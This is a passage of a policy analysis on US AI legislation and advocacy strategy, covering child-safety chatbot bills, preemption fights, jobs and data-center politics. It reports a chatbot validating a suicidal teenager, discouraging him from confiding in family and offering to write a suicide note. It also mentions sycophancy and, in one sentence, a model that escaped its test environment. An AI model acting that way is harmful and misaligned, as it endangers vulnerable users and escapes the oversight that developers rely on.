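A legislator doesn't have to believe any forecast about AI to vote for such a bill. "This isn't theoretical," Hawley told Koch of Fox News, adding that "these are real parents with real children". The experiments on stories and the Seismic test both suggest that this argument should work, since it has identifiable victims and parents who can speak for themselves. The parties can also vote the same way for different reasons, conservatives to defend the authority of parents and progressives to defend consumers against a powerful company.

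Chatbots also arrived in the middle of a long campaign against social media. The campaign's main federal proposal was the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate version would give platforms a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable steps to reduce harm from features such as endless scrolling. Congress had argued about the bill for years, so parents' groups already knew which offices to visit, and many legislators felt they had acted too late. "I'm done with 'trust us'," Senator Blumenthal said in a video on his office's website after the committee vote.

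In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta liable for harming young people's mental health. Janet Vestal Kelly, who runs the Alliance for a Better Future, said that technology companies had more lobbyists, "but we have leverage" (Mitchell, 2026, *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*).

The older campaign over social media also supplied remedies, but they may not suit chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a Washington technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and argues that many of them copy age checks, content restrictions and bans that did not work for social media.

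### The Raine testimony

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and on September 16 his father, Matthew, testified before Hawley's Senate subcommittee. Two mothers and representatives of Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association also testified. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, calls it the first major hearing lawmakers had held on AI chatbot safety.

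Raine's written statement in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) described how ChatGPT went from a homework helper to a confidant and then a "suicide coach". He said it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. It discouraged Adam from letting his family see his distress and offered to write a suicide note. Raine told the senators that Adam "could be anyone's child". This is a plaintiff's account, but Raine could quote from the conversations his family found on Adam's phone.

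Raine also complained about testing, much as frontier safety advocates have for years. Citing press reports, he said that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to beat Google to market. He quoted Sam Altman's remark, made on the day Adam died, that companies should release AI systems and learn from them while the stakes are "relatively low". "Low stakes for who?" Raine asked. He wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. His testimony strongly supported the case for mandatory testing, but the bill that came out of the hearing was mostly about age.

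### The GUARD Act

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, with Blumenthal and four other senators. By May 2026 it had 20 sponsors, according to U.S. Congress' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026). Seven were Republicans, including Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Mike Lee of Utah, and 13 were Democrats, including Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island.

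As introduced, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have required users of almost any chatbot to open an account and prove their age. The committee limited this to AI companions, which the amended text defines as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, for example by showing lasting affection or playing a persistent character. Companies would have to check users' ages with something like an official ID, a bank record or a verified app store account, and block minors.

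All public chatbots would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human, and could not pose as therapists, doctors or other licensed professionals. A company that knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that pushed minors toward suicide, or engaged them in sexual conversations, could be fined up to $250,000 per offense. The committee raised the maximum fine from $100,000.

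Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the committee vote on the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley says that the industry lobbied hard against the bill up to the last minute. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Roll Call that the bill would force companies to store sensitive documents that criminals could steal.

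Some opposition comes from outside the industry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the narrower definition but still opposes the bill. It points out that millions of Americans lack current ID or an account at a major bank, and that parents could not simply give permission for an isolated teenager to practice conversation with a chatbot. EFF also thinks that a customer service bot that responds sympathetically to frustration might count as a companion, and that small developers would block young users rather than risk the fines.

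The committee approved the bill unanimously despite these objections. On the same day, Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version. But the committee can't make Majority Leader Thune schedule a Senate debate. Hawley demanded that Thune bring the bill to the floor immediately and threatened to force the issue.

The bill appears not to have had a floor vote in either chamber by mid-November. By then, senators were trying to pass child-safety measures through the annual defense bill. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the leading amendment contained a different proposal, by Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms.

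### Banning companions or making them safer

John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026. It would let children use chatbots but require companies to assess the risks and install safeguards first. Independent auditors would check compliance every year, and the public would see summaries. According to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), the bill would also stop chatbots from mimicking emotions to isolate children or make them dependent, and require companies to alert parents when a child is in imminent danger. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

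California had faced a similar choice in October 2025. According to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are talking to a machine, and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that critics called much too broad. AB 1064 would have kept children away from any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that companies would respond by banning minors altogether. The GUARD Act would require such a ban for companion chatbots, yet it easily passed a Senate committee six months later.

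### What the bills would do about frontier AI

Some advocates hope that child-safety laws will also make frontier models safer. Raine described a chatbot that kept validating whatever Adam felt. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user *sycophancy*, and it comes largely from how a company trains the model. Adults use the same model, so a company that had to find and fix sycophancy or deception to protect children might learn to control them in general. Leicht therefore advises advocates to push for tests of these underlying tendencies and to oppose age gates, which change who uses a model but not the model itself.

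| Bill | Provision closest to deception or sycophancy | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, as amended | Chatbots may not claim to be human or answer deceptively when a user asks | On the Senate calendar, May 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Risk assessments, yearly audits, and no mimicking of emotions to make children dependent | In committee, June 2026 |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots must regularly remind users that they are machines | Signed, October 2025 |
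| AB 1064 | Companies may not offer children a companion that could foreseeably put validating them ahead of facts or safety | Vetoed, October 2025 |

The GUARD Act does little for frontier safety on this test. It deals with deception about only a few matters, chiefly whether the chatbot is human, and a company could probably comply with a fixed response. The committee made the bill less useful for this purpose. The original version applied to anyone who designed or developed a chatbot that posed a risk of encouraging minors into sexual conduct, which would have given developers a strong reason to test before release. The amended version applies only to those who make a chatbot publicly available, and only if the chatbot actually does the harm. Another new clause bars the attorney general from using the act to regulate AI development beyond its listed duties.

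The SAFE KIDS Act is more promising because it would create regular assessments and outside auditors. Auditors who learned to measure emotional manipulation could later look for other kinds of manipulation. But a company might satisfy the auditors with a filter on children's accounts, without retraining the model. AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed, came closest to regulating sycophancy itself.

None of the four bills would require a company to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, or to report what an unreleased model does inside the company. They would not have applied to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026, because it was not a companion talking to a child.

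A stronger connection is that some of the same senators work on both child safety and catastrophic risk. On October 1, 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy of Connecticut, another original sponsor of the GUARD Act, announced an AI Agent Accountability Act, and Hawley held a hearing on attacks by rogue AI, according to posts collected in Votewiser's *Josh Hawley MO Republican Senator*. Working together on chatbots may have made this easier, but it probably didn't introduce these senators to catastrophic risk, because Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed testing for loss of control a month before they introduced the GUARD Act.

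Leicht suggests building frontier safety into the child-safety provisions. If advocates add a separate section on advanced models, negotiators can drop it as soon as it threatens the popular part of the bill. An advocate could, for example, ask Curtis and Schiff to have their auditors test for deception in the model underlying the children's version. That would be a modest gain that still leaves out weapons and internal use.

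### Preemption in a child-safety bill

Opponents of state AI laws can also appeal to child safety. Leicht argued that a child-safety bill is an attractive place to attach preemption because Republicans would rally behind it and Democrats would not want to vote against protecting children in an election year. Blackburn had already tried to negotiate a child-safety exception during the fight over the 2025 moratorium.

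Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the industry super PAC Leading the Future, told Mitchell that child protections were the only way to win the child-safety coalition over to preemption. He called them both good policy and "smart politics". In June 2026, the White House offered Congress a deal of this kind, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). Congress would block state AI laws in exchange for the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns unauthorized digital copies of people.

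House Democrats had already shown that they would oppose a child-safety bill if it overrode too many state laws. The KIDS Act combined a version of the Kids Online Safety Act with rules for chatbots, including a requirement that chatbots disclose that they are not human. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) reports that the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 28 to 24 in March, with every Democrat voting no, partly because of its language preempting state laws. Feiner's *A leading kids safety bill has been poison pilled, supporters say* quotes advocates on the parents' side who thought that overriding state laws would be worse than doing nothing, which made the Democrats' vote easier to defend politically.

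Republicans then compromised. On June 22, the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, released a new version of the bill. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it would override state laws that conflict with it but preserve those that protect children more. The House passed the bill a week later by 267 to 117 (Axios, *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*, 2026).

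The House version still had no duty of care, which many senators and parents' groups considered essential. *Kids safety package wins House approval*, from Rep. Lieu's office, described the chances of a package clearing both chambers as dim. The White House also wanted a general ban on state AI laws, which would be much broader than the override in the KIDS Act and could reach frontier laws such as SB 53. Congress had not passed such a ban by the November elections.

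Child safety therefore helped the case for preemption less than its supporters had hoped. Democrats could vote against the package and say they were protecting children, because the state laws it would have replaced were often stronger. That defense would be harder to use if a deal preserved every state law on children and canceled only those on frontier AI. AI safety advocates would then depend on child-safety groups to reject an offer that gave those groups all they wanted.

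In October 2025, Leicht and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that safety advocates make a separate deal first, accepting broad preemption in return for federal rules on frontier AI. Leicht expected worries about children and jobs to drown out frontier safety as the public paid more attention to AI. Shakeel Hashim replied in Transformer that this was a reason to keep the groups raising those worries as allies. He argued that safety advocates would need them in later fights, and that they would be unlikely to help again if abandoned.

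### OpenAI's parents' coalition

AI companies have also campaigned for child-safety laws of their own. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed AB 1064, a bill co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Three months after the governor vetoed the bill, the two organizations merged their competing ballot initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (OpenAI and Common Sense Media, 2026). It would have required age checks, parental controls and yearly audits, and banned chatbots from simulating romance with children.

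Other groups suspected that the measure was meant to protect OpenAI. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined a coalition that urged the company to withdraw it. The coalition argued that the protections were too narrow and that the measure would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations.

The sponsors had meanwhile put the initiative on hold to negotiate with the legislature. A new group, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, asked child-safety organizations to endorse its priorities in emails that did not mention OpenAI. Futurism's *Open Secrets* recounts that the San Francisco Standard then revealed that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the group. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had pledged $10 million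 to promote the act. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" on learning of OpenAI's role, and at least two groups left the coalition.

The priorities were vague and fairly uncontroversial, so the groups that left seem to have objected mainly to the secrecy. Corporate support doesn't prove that a bill is weak. On August 28, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in strong support of SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots and children. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had also written AB 1064, was one of its authors.

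A bill's details are a better guide to what it would do than its supporters' names. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have been helping states draft chatbot rules while trying to exempt some of their key products. An aide who receives such a draft can check which products it leaves out, whether families can still sue, and whether it overrides any stronger state law.

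## Jobs, creative work and the cost of living

Worries about money lead legislators even further from frontier AI than worries about children do. Workers fear that AI will take their jobs, performers object that it copies their work and voices, and households blame data centers for higher utility bills. Each complaint has its own lobby and remedy, and hardly any of the remedies would require a company to test a dangerous model. But advocates want these groups as allies because union members and angry ratepayers far outnumber the members of AI safety groups.

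### Counting lost jobs

In February 2026, Senator Hawley put Americans losing access to paid work "at the top of the list" of AI's risks, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Three months earlier, he and Senator Warner had introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Under the bill, large companies and federal agencies would regularly tell the Labor Department how AI was affecting their layoffs and hiring, and the department would publish the results, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025).

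Hawley cited forecasts that AI could push unemployment to 10 or 20 percent within five years. His cosponsor, Senator Mark Warner, sounded more hopeful in *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), which stresses that "good policy starts with good data". Senators can vote to count layoffs without agreeing on whether there will be many. Two Democrats and the Republican delegate from Guam introduced a House version in June 2026. On December 3, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) still described the bill as a proposal.

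| Federal bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (November 2025) | Hawley (R), Warner (D) | Require reports on AI-related layoffs and hiring |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (December 2025) | Jim Banks (R), John Hickenlooper (D) | Add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (September 2026) | Mark Kelly (D) | Make the companies that profit most from AI pay into a federal fund for workers |
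| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (October 2026) | Ron Wyden (D) | Double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps |

The two bipartisan bills would mainly collect information, while Democrats introduced the two expensive ones. This fits what Jacobson and colleagues found in the states, where Republicans accepted a duty to inform more readily than stronger remedies. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, counts six federal bills on the subject in the year to March 15, 2026. They mainly aimed to gather data and support training. GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI.

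New York's experience supports that doubt. In 2025, the state began asking employers to disclose in their layoff notices whether AI was a reason. A year later, no company had cited AI. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. That was 21 percent of all the cuts it counted in 2026. Some companies may be more willing to tell investors that AI has made them more efficient than to tell a state agency that it replaced their workers.

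Unions have responded by asking for stronger disclosure laws. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 951, which Newsom signed in September 2026. From July 2027, employers will have to give notice when AI causes mass layoffs, and the state will publish quarterly totals. In New York, union leaders joined legislators in August to urge Governor Kathy Hochul to sign a bill requiring private employers to report how AI affects their workforce, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

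There is still little evidence of mass job losses from AI. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that witnesses at a July Senate hearing largely played down the prospect. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, said early evidence did "not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss". She saw slower hiring of young workers in the most exposed fields rather than layoffs, and noted that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative models came out. Another witness worried that companies were automating the work through which junior staff learn to become managers.

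An advocate who tells a senator that AI has already caused mass unemployment is therefore easy to refute. It is safer to say that young people are having trouble entering some occupations and that AI may be one reason.

### What unions ask for

Unions and their allies set out their demands in a spring 2026 letter to Congress, published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The signatories included the AFL-CIO, the Service Employees International Union, the Communications Workers of America and the United Food and Commercial Workers. They warned that employers' use of AI could lead to discrimination, invade workers' privacy and make families less secure. They asked Congress for national protections that would be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further.

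Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed the letter even though it doesn't mention extinction or ask for tests of frontier models. The Future of Life Institute added its name after Congress had received the letter. All three had good reason to sign, because a federal floor would leave state laws such as SB 53 in force. The unions want the same floor to protect state laws on workplace surveillance and layoffs.

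Organized labor opposes preemption, but what else it wants is unclear. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO probably couldn't give a clear answer about AI policy. Unions have won their clearest protections in contracts. After the 2023 strikes, Hollywood studios agreed not to replace writers with generative AI, and actors gained control over digital copies of themselves and the right to be paid when those copies are used. These contracts bind the studios but don't affect how AI companies develop their models.

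Some unions also support the idea of taxing AI companies. Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) includes praise for his bill from Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers. The bill would pay for training and a stronger safety net, so unions could show their members a benefit even if AI development does not slow down.

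### Sanders's case

Senator Sanders has made the most dramatic argument about jobs. In October 2025, his staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee asked ChatGPT to read federal job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. The resulting report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), estimates that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, including those of 89 percent of fast food and counter workers and 64 percent of accountants.

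The staff acknowledged that the estimate had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and represented only one possible future. Another weakness is that an employer may find a person cheaper than a machine that can do the same task, or may give the worker other things to do. Sanders's remedies included a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and a rule that workers elect at least 45 percent of a large company's board. Some of these ideas predate ChatGPT. The remedies would spread the gains from AI more widely but would not restrict what companies can build.

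By December 2026, Sanders was putting more weight on extinction. *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes a Senate speech in which Sanders planned to argue that human survival was at stake, as well as the economy. He still warned of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs" (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Combining the two arguments could put off some of his own supporters. Merchant said that Sanders's earlier remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left", where many think that companies exaggerate what AI can do.

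Sanders will soon have more power over the jobs issue than over superintelligence. Gioino reports that he is set to chair the labor committee in January. The Senate sent the Hawley-Warner bill to that committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), and Sanders could give it a hearing if the sponsors reintroduce it. His bill to ban superintelligence went to the Commerce Committee, where it hasn't moved since September.

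### A popular message about a private problem

Messages about jobs scored highest in Seismic's message test, but people in its focus groups mostly treated losing work as a personal problem rather than a political one. These findings are compatible, because someone may pick a message about jobs because it is frightening without believing that a senator can do anything about job losses.

People's reasons for calling an official also depend on what they fear. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people often talked about respect and about being replaceable, although American unemployment was only 4.2 percent at the time. Someone who is afraid of becoming replaceable can learn a new skill or work harder. But a parent can't retrain a chatbot and a homeowner can't build a power line, so they have more reason to call an official.

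A poll in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by the Democratic firm Blue Rose Research, seems to contradict the focus groups. In it, 79 percent of respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, while 56 percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year. But the poll question mentioned the government, and people may readily agree that the government should have a plan without thinking of it when they talk about their own careers.

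The poll also shows how much wording matters. Only 52 percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year for any reason. That includes losing a job to AI, so the figure for AI should be no higher. Mentioning AI apparently made some people more worried.

When Blue Rose asked about priorities, 58 percent of respondents preferred help for displaced workers, even if it limited tech companies' profits, and 20 percent preferred incentives for companies to innovate. Trump voters chose help for workers by 50 percent to 24. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, objects that the question forces a false choice between workers and companies. The objection is fair, and the percentages probably overstate support for any actual law. Still, an advocate talking to a worried worker has to name something government could change, as this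 question does.

Retraining is the easiest remedy to pass because it still treats job loss as a private problem. The government pays, the worker adapts, and the AI company carries on as before. Most people in the Blue Rose poll preferred a different approach, with 54 percent wanting the government to make sure there were new jobs for people who lost theirs and 17 percent wanting direct payments.

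### Voices, faces and songs

Performers have a narrower complaint than other workers, and it has led to stronger laws. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Governor Bill Lee signed in March 2024, is the best-known example. The state already protected names and likenesses, and the act added voices, including imitations. It also lets people sue companies whose tools mainly serve to copy someone without permission. Both chambers of the Republican-controlled legislature passed it unanimously. Republicans could see it as protecting property and one of Nashville's main industries. The same concerns help explain why Senator Blackburn worried about the 2025 moratorium's effect on the state's musicians.

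The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right nationwide. Blackburn and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, sponsored it with the Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware and Amy Klobuchar. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the major record labels support the bill, as do OpenAI and YouTube, which backed the version introduced in April 2025. The bill would also benefit the technology industry by protecting platforms from lawsuits if they promptly remove unauthorized copies after a complaint.

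Congress had not passed the bill by June 2026, when the White House offered it as part of a trade for preemption. In August, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe, showed only one enacted law. That law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, deals with intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes.

Neither ELVIS nor NO FAKES settles the other big dispute, over companies training AI on copyrighted songs, books and films without paying for them. That issue may appeal more to voters. In Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a message promising to require permission and payment for creative work raised support for a candidate by 1.3 percentage points, as much as a message about children's safety did.

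Performers have also supported AI safety bills that don't directly benefit them. In 2024, SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic risk. The endorsement gave the bill's sponsors a famous ally from outside the technology world, which was useful in a state where Hollywood has political influence. On September 17, Newsom signed two of the union's own priorities, a bill on contracts for digital copies of performers and another on digital copies of dead performers, but he vetoed SB 1047 twelve days later.

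The endorsement showed that performers would publicly support a frontier safety bill. There is no sign that it hurt SAG-AFTRA or came close to changing Newsom's mind. Other creative workers have since allied with safety groups, and the Writers Guild of America West and the National Association of Voice Actors both signed the 2026 letter on workers.

Individual artists sometimes go much further than their unions. In *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*, Mickle describes Jack Gardner, a rock bassist in Boise who was upset to discover AI-made songs that drew on copyrighted music. He and his wife, Cathryn, started a local branch of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt AI development. By about April 2026, the branch had ten volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition to slow AI.

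### Data centers and household bills

The third complaint is the easiest to organize around, because opponents have a specific site to oppose and a planning meeting to attend. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, where the usual attendance was about three. More than a hundred spoke against a billion-dollar data center, and the meeting lasted past two in the morning. The township paused data center development for six months, and the developer withdrew. Understanding AI cites an analysis by the energy publication Heatmap that found more than 25 projects were canceled in 2025 after local opposition.

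Data centers use little water compared with factories or farms, though water is what opponents mention most often. The concern about electricity is better founded, because data centers use a great deal of power and utilities sometimes pass the cost of new equipment on to all their customers. Politicians of both parties have responded. Hawley says that people in Missouri are "very, very concerned about their electricity bills going up", and in Georgia, Democrats promising lower rates won seats on the utility commission for the first time in over 20 years. Trump issued a proclamation that technology companies must pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure their data centers need.

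By late 2026, 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). But someone who opposes a local data center may be happy for AI development to continue. *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (Political Wire, 2026) cites an October CNBC poll in which nearly 55 percent of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent wanted a pause. Only 29 percent of them would support a data center within ten miles of home.

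Democratic strategists want to connect these local fights to the cost of living. Blue Rose Research writes that voters see AI and rising costs as "one unified threat" from a system rigged for the elite. In Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, Hashim argues that AI also makes computers and game consoles more expensive by using up the supply of memory chips. The article cites a survey in which 81 percent of economists expected AI to add to inflation in the coming year. Representative Pallone has already used price rises to argue for a halt to data center construction, a proposal Hashim calls crude and likely to backfire.

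Blue Rose's own results support this strategy less than its slogan suggests. When the firm showed respondents random pairs of concerns about data centers, they picked higher utility costs 64 percent of the time, more than any other concern. And 59 percent thought more AI would mean more data centers and higher bills for them. But in the firm's test of messages for candidates for governor, two messages about data centers and costs each raised support by only 0.6 points, half as much as the messages about artists and children. A promise that people, rather than machines, would make important decisions about health care and jobs raised support by 1.9 points.

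One of the weak messages also attacked Trump and his billionaire donors, which may have put some voters off. Perhaps voters angry about data centers already supported the Democrat. The test measured support for candidates, so it can't show which message would best help pass a law. It suggests a common worry about household bills may not win many new votes.

### What safety advocates gain

A frontier AI company could pay for its own electricity, license every song and fund a retraining program, and still release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Limits on data centers come closest to constraining such a company, because training its models takes enormous computing power. But a town that rejects a data center may only cause it to be built elsewhere. After withdrawing a project in Matthews, North Carolina, a data center developer proposed a similar one about a hundred miles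 north. OpenAI has also announced a huge data center in the United Arab Emirates.

Safety advocates' alliance with unions and musicians has so far mainly helped them fight federal preemption. A union that wants to keep a state law on layoffs and a musician who wants to keep the ELVIS Act both have reason to oppose a blanket federal override, and their opposition also protects state laws on frontier AI. Advocates can strengthen this alliance without persuading anyone that AI might end humanity. They can also ask their partners to add one frontier safety measure to a joint list of demands, if they are prepared to work for the partners' bills in return.

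The alliance is vulnerable because Congress or the industry could satisfy each partner separately. The White House has already offered performers the NO FAKES Act in exchange for preemption, and a company can ease a town's opposition if it pays for its own power plant. Construction unions may change sides, since data centers bring work for their members. These allies also disagree with safety advocates about the technology. Many on the labor left expect AI to do shoddy work at low cost, while safety advocates fear it because they expect it to become extremely capable.

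## Campaigning against Big Tech: gains and costs

Unions and safety groups may disagree about how capable AI will become, but both can agree that technology companies shouldn't write their own rules. Advocates who campaign against "Big Tech", meaning the largest technology companies and the people who run them, build on that agreement. They shift the debate from what AI may do to whether anyone should trust its makers.

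Legislators can act on distrust of Big Tech more easily than on a warning about superintelligence, which requires them to judge a technical forecast. Whatever they expect AI to become capable of, they only have to believe that companies make more money by moving fast, that these companies have broken promises before, and that somebody else should therefore check their work.

Many voters already distrust the industry's assurances. In a March 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, 67 percent distrusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say AI won't cause widespread job losses, and 26 percent trusted them. *TOP National CEO Poll June 2025* (2025), by the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the big companies, asked 541 voters whom they trusted most to make technology policy. State governments were chosen by 28 percent, the federal government by 24 percent, and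 the companies' executives by 7 percent, while 41 percent weren't sure. So advocates who have shown that a company is untrustworthy still have to explain why a government agency would do better.

### Left and right versions

The argument is easiest to use against preemption, because the companies' interest in it is obvious. During the 2025 fight over the moratorium, Senator Cantwell called the compromise text "Section 230 on steroids". Section 230 is the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and many legislators in both parties regret how broad that protection is. Cantwell's phrase let them oppose the moratorium as a repeat of that mistake, without forming a view on AI. *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet*, from the progressive group Demand Progress, likewise describes preemption as "Big Tech's Push to Ban State AI Laws".

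After the Senate removed the moratorium, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a Republican, wrote, "This is how you take on big tech!" The Markup also quotes Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia celebrating that "federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now". Conservatives like these cast the companies as opponents of the states and the family. Steve Bannon and the other signers of the May 2026 letter to Trump complained that "unelected elites" were experimenting on the public.

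On the left, the opposing sides are billionaires and workers. "Who is pushing AI? Musk. Bezos. Zuckerberg. Ellison," Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in a March 2026 post reproduced in *Why everyone loves Amazon* (Singh, 2026). He added that what they want "is not what working families need".

The left and right agree more on blaming Big Tech than on how to use the law against it. The political scientist Kyle Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, compares Senator Hawley with Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. They sound alike, but Khan went to court to stop mergers, while Hawley's technology bills have concentrated on Section 230 and banning TikTok.

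### What it costs

Some AI companies support some regulation, and a bill's sponsors can cite that support when opponents say the rules would ruin the industry. Attacking the whole industry could drive these companies away. Dave Vorland, who works for a technology trade group, argues in CalMatters' *Democrats have lost Silicon Valley* (2026) that many founders and investors concluded that Democrats "still wanted tech money but no longer respected tech expertise".

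So far, the language doesn't seem to have put off Anthropic, the AI company that has spent most visibly on candidates who favor regulation. Dayen (2026) found that Anthropic's Democratic super PAC promised on its website to support "Democrats who put people before Big Tech". Anthropic can use this slogan partly because few voters would think of it as Big Tech. About four in ten people in the poll that Singh describes had never heard of the company. Google, Microsoft and Meta also build frontier models, but they can't avoid the label this way.

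Campaigning against Big Tech probably loses advocates more support among pro-business Republicans. In June 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. Big Tech led by 52 percent to 47, whereas in 2019 big government had led by 58 to 35. But Republicans were evenly split, and very conservative voters still chose big government by 11 points. In a Blue Rose Research poll, 41 percent of Trump voters said the country is rigged for the elite, while 47 percent said things are mostly fair.

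Republicans have also warmed to AI companies relative to Democrats. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by May 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to Axios (2026). Progressives who campaign against Big Tech often target Trump as well. In January 2026, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) promoted a poll on his "cozy relationship with Big Tech". This message may please Democrats, but a Republican senator can't easily repeat it, and Democrats will need at least a few Republican votes to pass a safety bill.

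A third drawback is that people who see the problem as corporate power tend to propose remedies that may not prevent a catastrophe, such as breaking companies up or making them easier to sue. A breakup could leave several smaller companies racing each other to train the same dangerous models. Liability gives companies good reason to be careful, but courts act after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

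Some on the anti-monopoly left doubt that new safety laws are necessary. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws. They suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because the companies are burning through investors' money. A legislator who accepts this argument will suspect that a safety bill is a favor to the companies it regulates.

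Distrust of companies can still lead to support for testing. It led Bannon and his allies to demand that government test and approve models before release. The consumer groups that signed the September 2026 letter to senators asked for independent testing on the same grounds. An advocate can keep the argument focused on frontier AI by saying specifically that companies shouldn't decide whether their own models are safe.

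### The charge of coziness

Advocates who tell legislators not to trust AI companies will face questions about their own ties to those companies. In early 2026, Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Sanders, accused traditional AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development". He contrasted them with "those of us who have far more committed views around pausing their AI development", according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*.

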